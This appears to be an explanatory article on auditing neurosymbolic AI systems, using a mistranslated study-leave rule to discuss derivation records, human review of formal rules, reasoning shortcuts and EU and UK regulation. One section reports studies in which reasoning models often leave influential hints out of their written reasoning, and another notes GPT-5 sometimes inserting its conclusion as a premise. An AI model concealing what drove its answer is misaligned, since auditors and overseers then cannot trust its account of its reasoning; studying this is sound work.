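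The translation step also needs checking. Klaus and colleagues mention an independent analysis that found differences in meaning between some Rust code and Hax's translation of it, so they used Hax only for simple functions. Cryspen, the company that maintains Hax, also publishes cryptographic libraries with verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (February 2026) reports five vulnerabilities in those libraries. Cryspen replied with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification. Before relying on any "verified" library, a buyer needs to know which functions the proofs cover, which properties they establish, and whether they apply to the code as written or to a translation of it.

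## What an auditor can learn from the record

An auditor usually starts with one decision and works back to its causes. The main questions are which rule and facts produced the decision, whether a rerun gives the same result, what would have changed the outcome, and which past cases a corrected rule would affect. An auditor can answer all of these from a complete derivation record. The record doesn't show why the language model translated the text as it did, or whether the model left out a sentence.

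### One refused application

Elena applies for study leave on the day she completes twelve months of service. She has no final warning. The handbook requires "at least twelve months", but the language model wrote "more than twelve", so the system refuses. The employer has confirmed that nobody outside the rule may take leave, so the rule uses `<->`, meaning "exactly when":

```
Application 4417     Elena, study leave: refused
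Rule L1, version 3   for every employee x:
                     MayTake(x) <-> Months(x) > 12 and not FinalWarning(x)
                     source: handbook, section 6.2
Fact 1               Months(elena) = 12          source: staff file
Fact 2               not FinalWarning(elena)     source: warnings register
Step 1               not (Months(elena) > 12)    Fact 1 and arithmetic
Step 2               not MayTake(elena)          Rule L1 and step 1
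```

The record shows which rule decided the case. Step 2 depends on version 3 of rule L1. The auditor can follow the source pointer to section 6.2, where the words "at least" reveal the mistake.

The record shows that the refusal depends only on Fact 1. No step uses Fact 2, so an error in the warnings register could not have caused the refusal. However, a proof of refusal needs only one failed condition. If Elena had eight months of service and a final warning, the solver could stop after finding that her service was too short. She might then wait until she had served long enough and be refused again because of the warning. To list every reason, the system has to test each condition separately.

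A deterministic solver rerun with the same version and settings returns the same answer from the same rule and facts, unless it runs out of time. But rerunning the language model may not reproduce its mistranslation of section 6.2.

**What would have changed the outcome.** The solver can keep the rule fixed and search for the smallest change to the facts that would allow the leave, which is thirteen months of service instead of twelve. Changing `>` to `>=` in the rule would also allow it, without changing the facts. Either Elena has to wait another month or she was denied leave by mistake, and only the handbook can show which. The counterexamples that ARc returns also identify facts that would change a verdict.

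**Which past cases a corrected rule affects.** The old and new rules disagree about an employee exactly when this holds:

```
Months(x) = 12 and not FinalWarning(x)
```

Suppose the employer has 1,840 stored applications, including 23 from people with exactly twelve months of service, two of whom had final warnings. Correcting the rule would then reverse 21 refusals. If the system had stored only the answers, nobody could produce a list of those 21 refusals. If the model had translated the handbook again for each application, the auditor would have to check every stored rule separately. The list omits employees who heard about Elena's refusal and never applied.

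### What the record leaves out

The record contains the mistaken rule but not the cause of the mistake. The model may have copied a pattern from an example in its prompt or relied on another employer's policy from its training data. If the builder stored the prompt, the model version and the raw output, an auditor can repeat the translation a hundred times and count how often "more than" appears. Changing one part of the prompt at a time may reveal what makes the error more likely. Neither test establishes why the model made the mistake in the original run.

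Omissions are harder to find. Suppose section 6.4 of the handbook also counts service with any company the employer has taken over, and Elena worked for one of those companies for three years. If the model wrote no rule for section 6.4, every step in her record would still be valid and every source pointer accurate. An auditor could find the gap only by starting from the handbook and checking that each sentence has a rule or needs none. AWS's fidelity report, which links rules to source statements, would help with this if it also listed statements without a rule.

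Irrelevant text in the input can also affect a translation. Elena's file might include a manager's note that the team is short-staffed in March. If the note made the model more likely to misread her start date, the record would contain the wrong date and a pointer to the file, but nothing about the note.

### How a model's written reasoning compares

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might hope to use that text as a record. Researchers test whether the record is reliable by adding a hint to a question, such as a user's opinion about the answer. They select the cases in which the model follows the hint and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the text has left out something that influenced the answer.

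Studies differ widely on how often models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention hints, acknowledging some types as little as 25% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates, but they depend on how the text is judged. The overall rate was 69.7% by one classifier and 82.6% by another, and even the higher figure means that the reasoning omitted about one influential hint in six. The classifiers differed by 43 percentage points on hints that encouraged agreement with the user. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints there, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study.

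Training a model to reason at length seems to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models. But users often see only the final answer, not the thinking text before it. In a keyword analysis cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, models acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of thinking texts and 28.6% of answers. An organisation that stores only the answers would therefore lose much of the evidence.

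In an executed derivation, the solver computes the answer from the stored premises. Without Fact 1, it could not derive the refusal of Elena's leave, and with thirteen months instead of twelve, it would approve the leave. By contrast, deleting a sentence from a model's written reasoning may not change the model's answer.

This advantage applies only to the steps after translation. If a hint leads the model to write `Months(elena) = 11`, the solver uses that fact like any other, and the hint doesn't appear in the record. The advantage also disappears if the program only prints an answer that the model has already worked out, as some programs did in the tests by Amonkar and colleagues.

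The reasoning a model writes while translating is still worth storing. A remark such as "I take this to mean more than a year" shows the auditor where to look first. The auditor still has to compare the rule with the handbook even if the reasoning contains no such remark.

### Whether people can check formal rules

To find Elena's error, someone has to notice that `>` does not mean "at least". Researchers often describe formal rules as readable without testing the claim. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic rules interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

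Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 people using signal temporal logic (STL), which is used to state what must hold always or at some point within a period. Participants saw the starting map for a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team's movements, such as keeping away from red players throughout the game. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some plan could obey them and still lose, or no plan could obey them.

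Participants answered 30 questions each and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, perhaps because they stopped looking after finding one winning plan.

Knowledge of formal methods helped only a little. The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Participants preferred indented English to formulas and decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. With English, readers don't have to interpret symbols, but they still have to work out everything the rules permit.

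Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. The 55 participants chose only between "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would give 50%. In two of the groups, people had to draw three winning paths before approving a set of rules, or one losing path before rejecting it:

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
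|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths required, with feedback on whether each obeyed the rules | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and these figures exclude eight people who gave up. When the rules were faulty, people who wrongly approved them were more likely than those who correctly rejected them to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. The people who approved the rules understood them well enough to find winning paths but missed the losing one. One participant had a better method, which was to imagine a robot trying to get caught.

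These results may not carry over to a leave policy, because rules about movement over time are harder to think through than a rule with two conditions, and most participants were new to the task. But trained readers also have trouble with reasoning. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students on a formal methods course were right 89% of the time about the symbols of the specification language Z, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

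### Reviewers who trust what looks rigorous

A clear structure can make an argument look easier to check than it is. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people check reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. Some of the examples contained one deliberate error. These are the results for four of the formats:

| Format | People who preferred it | Correct reasoning flagged as wrong | Errors located |
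|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. But the more structured formats also led people to see errors that weren't there, so reviewers were not simply approving whatever looked organised. The study had only 42 examples with errors and used no formal logic. Its results are still a reason to measure how many planted errors reviewers find, instead of asking which format they like.

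### Asking about cases instead of formulas

A personnel manager who can't read rule L1 can still say whether someone with exactly twelve months of service should get leave. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses such judgments to choose among formulas. A program starts with a large set of candidate formulas and finds a behaviour that some of them allow and others forbid. The user labels the behaviour as acceptable or not, and the program discards every candidate inconsistent with the label.

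One question about Elena's case would separate "more than twelve" from "at least twelve". If every question divided the candidate formulas evenly, twenty answers would be enough to choose among a million, because 2^20 is about 1.05 million. Real questions divide them less evenly. The method fails if no candidate is right, for example if none counts Elena's service with the other company.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software look for edge cases and show them to reviewers. The access-policy tool by Vatsa and colleagues showed that software support can make a large difference.

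It is doubtful that language models can replace these reviewers. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), models reported more errors in generated specifications than people did. Their agreement with people was 0.218, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The study recommends having people find the errors and a model repair them. Teaching more people to read formal rules is another option. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that introduces temporal logic, but its designers have not yet studied how much players learn.

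### Valid rules with the wrong concepts

A reviewer can confirm that a rule is right and still be misled about the facts if a name such as "green light" doesn't mean what it appears to mean. This can happen in neurosymbolic predictors, in which a neural network recognises features and a logical rule restricts the outputs. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, give the example of a rule that a car can move forward if the light is green and the road is clear. The predictor gives zero probability to any output that breaks the rule, which keeps its labels consistent with each other but doesn't ensure that "green" refers to green lights.

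Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and engineers train the network on images labelled only "stop" or "go". The network can then satisfy the rule in many ways:

| What is in the image | Concepts the network can report and still be right about stopping | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | 1 |
| Red light only | red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |
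| Both | red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |

If the network treats each kind of scene consistently, there are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible ways to assign the concepts. All 27 give perfect decisions and obey the rule, but only one uses the names correctly. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues, who analysed this problem in 2023, call the other 26 "reasoning shortcuts". A system that has learned one of these shortcuts might record "red light, therefore stop" for a pedestrian.

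The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. For example, an ambulance in an emergency may drive through a red light if nobody is crossing. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would let the ambulance drive on while people are crossing.

Several remedies reduce the number of shortcuts:

- **Label the concepts.** People mark red lights and pedestrians in some of the training images. This addresses the problem directly but takes more work.
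- **Add another task.** If the network also learns when to sound a warning for pedestrians, only 4 of the 27 assignments remain. It could still be wrong about the light whenever a pedestrian is present.
- **Separate the concepts.** If one part of the network sees only the traffic light and another sees only the people, the intended assignment is the only one left in this example.
- **Compare several networks.** If networks with equally good decisions disagree about a concept, the system can mark that concept as unreliable.

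A language model starts with some knowledge of what words mean, so it is less likely to swap their meanings than a network that learns from labels alone. But a model trained only on whether its final decisions are right could still learn to use `FinalWarning` for any employee with a poor record. Auditors can test for this by comparing a sample of the model's `FinalWarning` facts with the staff files. Accurate decisions don't show that the facts are right, because Bortolotti and colleagues found that even errors in the rules can have little effect on a system's predictions.

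### Symbolic structure inside the network

Researchers are also trying to inspect the inside of neural networks, which could eventually help auditors understand the translation step. Networks store information as vectors, long lists of numbers with no obvious structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these vectors nevertheless encode symbols in particular positions.

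Adding one vector per word can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because the sum is the same. Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed a solution in 1990 that pairs each item, or filler, with its position, or role. "Cats" might fill the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. In the version McCoy and colleagues use, the whole structure becomes:

**representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b**

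Here f is the vector for a filler and r is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b convert the total into the network's format. McCoy and colleagues fitted these values to the vectors of seven language models. They then studied one, GPT-OSS-20B, in detail on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. When they replaced its vectors for the input with the approximations, average accuracy fell by no more than 2.36 percentage points on any task.

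They also edited individual parts of the structure. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, its behaviour changed as intended 90.3% of the time on average.

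An auditor might one day use such a method to check whether a model had attached a final warning to the right employee before it wrote any logic. Researchers must currently propose the roles themselves, so the method works best on sentences with a known pattern. It also requires access to a model's internal values, and the study of GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 hours on specialised processors. The method shows how the model represents its input but not how it turns that input into an answer, so an auditor could not yet use it to explain why the model wrote "more than".

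### Claims about auditable AI

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, argue that neurosymbolic systems are auditable by design. They judge systems on three abilities: verification, which means proving that a system obeys a rule; traceability, which means reconstructing how it reached a decision; and correction, which means fixing it without retraining. These are useful headings for an audit, but several of the survey's claims are too strong:

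| Claim in the survey | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| An auditor can trace any error in a pipeline to either a wrong concept or a wrong rule | If the model omits section 6.4 of the handbook, the record has no faulty entry to find |
| If a solver produces the final answer, the neural network can't introduce a false result | The network can write false premises. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes added the conclusion itself |
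| Editing a knowledge graph corrects a model's reasoning instantly | In the tests by Pham and colleagues, prompt-based systems often failed to give the new answer after an edit |
| A planner with logical constraints never generates unsafe plans | The survey gives the same planner's safety rate as 95.2% for drones |

The survey also reports that clinicians' trust rose from about 67% to 94% when they received neurosymbolic explanations. It attributes this result to several studies but cites only one. Trust is also a poor measure of an explanation, since participants in Siu and colleagues' study were often confident in wrong answers. A better test would measure whether explanations lead clinicians to reject more of the wrong recommendations.

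Guo and colleagues warn that an auditor can't rely on a log if the system's actual computation differed from the logic recorded in it, and they call for standard ways to measure that difference.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs but not derivations. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It sets minimum contents for these logs only for certain biometric systems. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log with the time, the input and the answer might meet these duties without identifying the rule under which Elena was refused, and a company that deleted it after six months might be unable to answer a later complaint.

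Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that human overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring and some employment decisions, though a lawyer would have to judge whether decisions about study leave are among them.

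The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the current consolidated text before planning around any of these dates.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be. A solver can calculate that for Elena, although "thirteen months" would be a misleading explanation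 if the rule was wrong.

The AI Act's maximum penalty for breaching the duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Guo and colleagues give the Act's maximum for credit scoring as €20 million or 4%, which are the GDPR's figures.

Financial regulators go further and ask banks to test the systems they use. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator expects these banks to keep an inventory of models, document their assumptions and limits, monitor their performance and have independent reviewers validate them. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex decision rules that materially affect the business, even if those rules don't count as models. A bank that used a language model to turn its lending policy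 into rules would therefore have reason to validate both the translation and the rules. A complete derivation record would make the rules much easier to test, but to test the translation, reviewers would still need the original policy and a set of cases with known answers.
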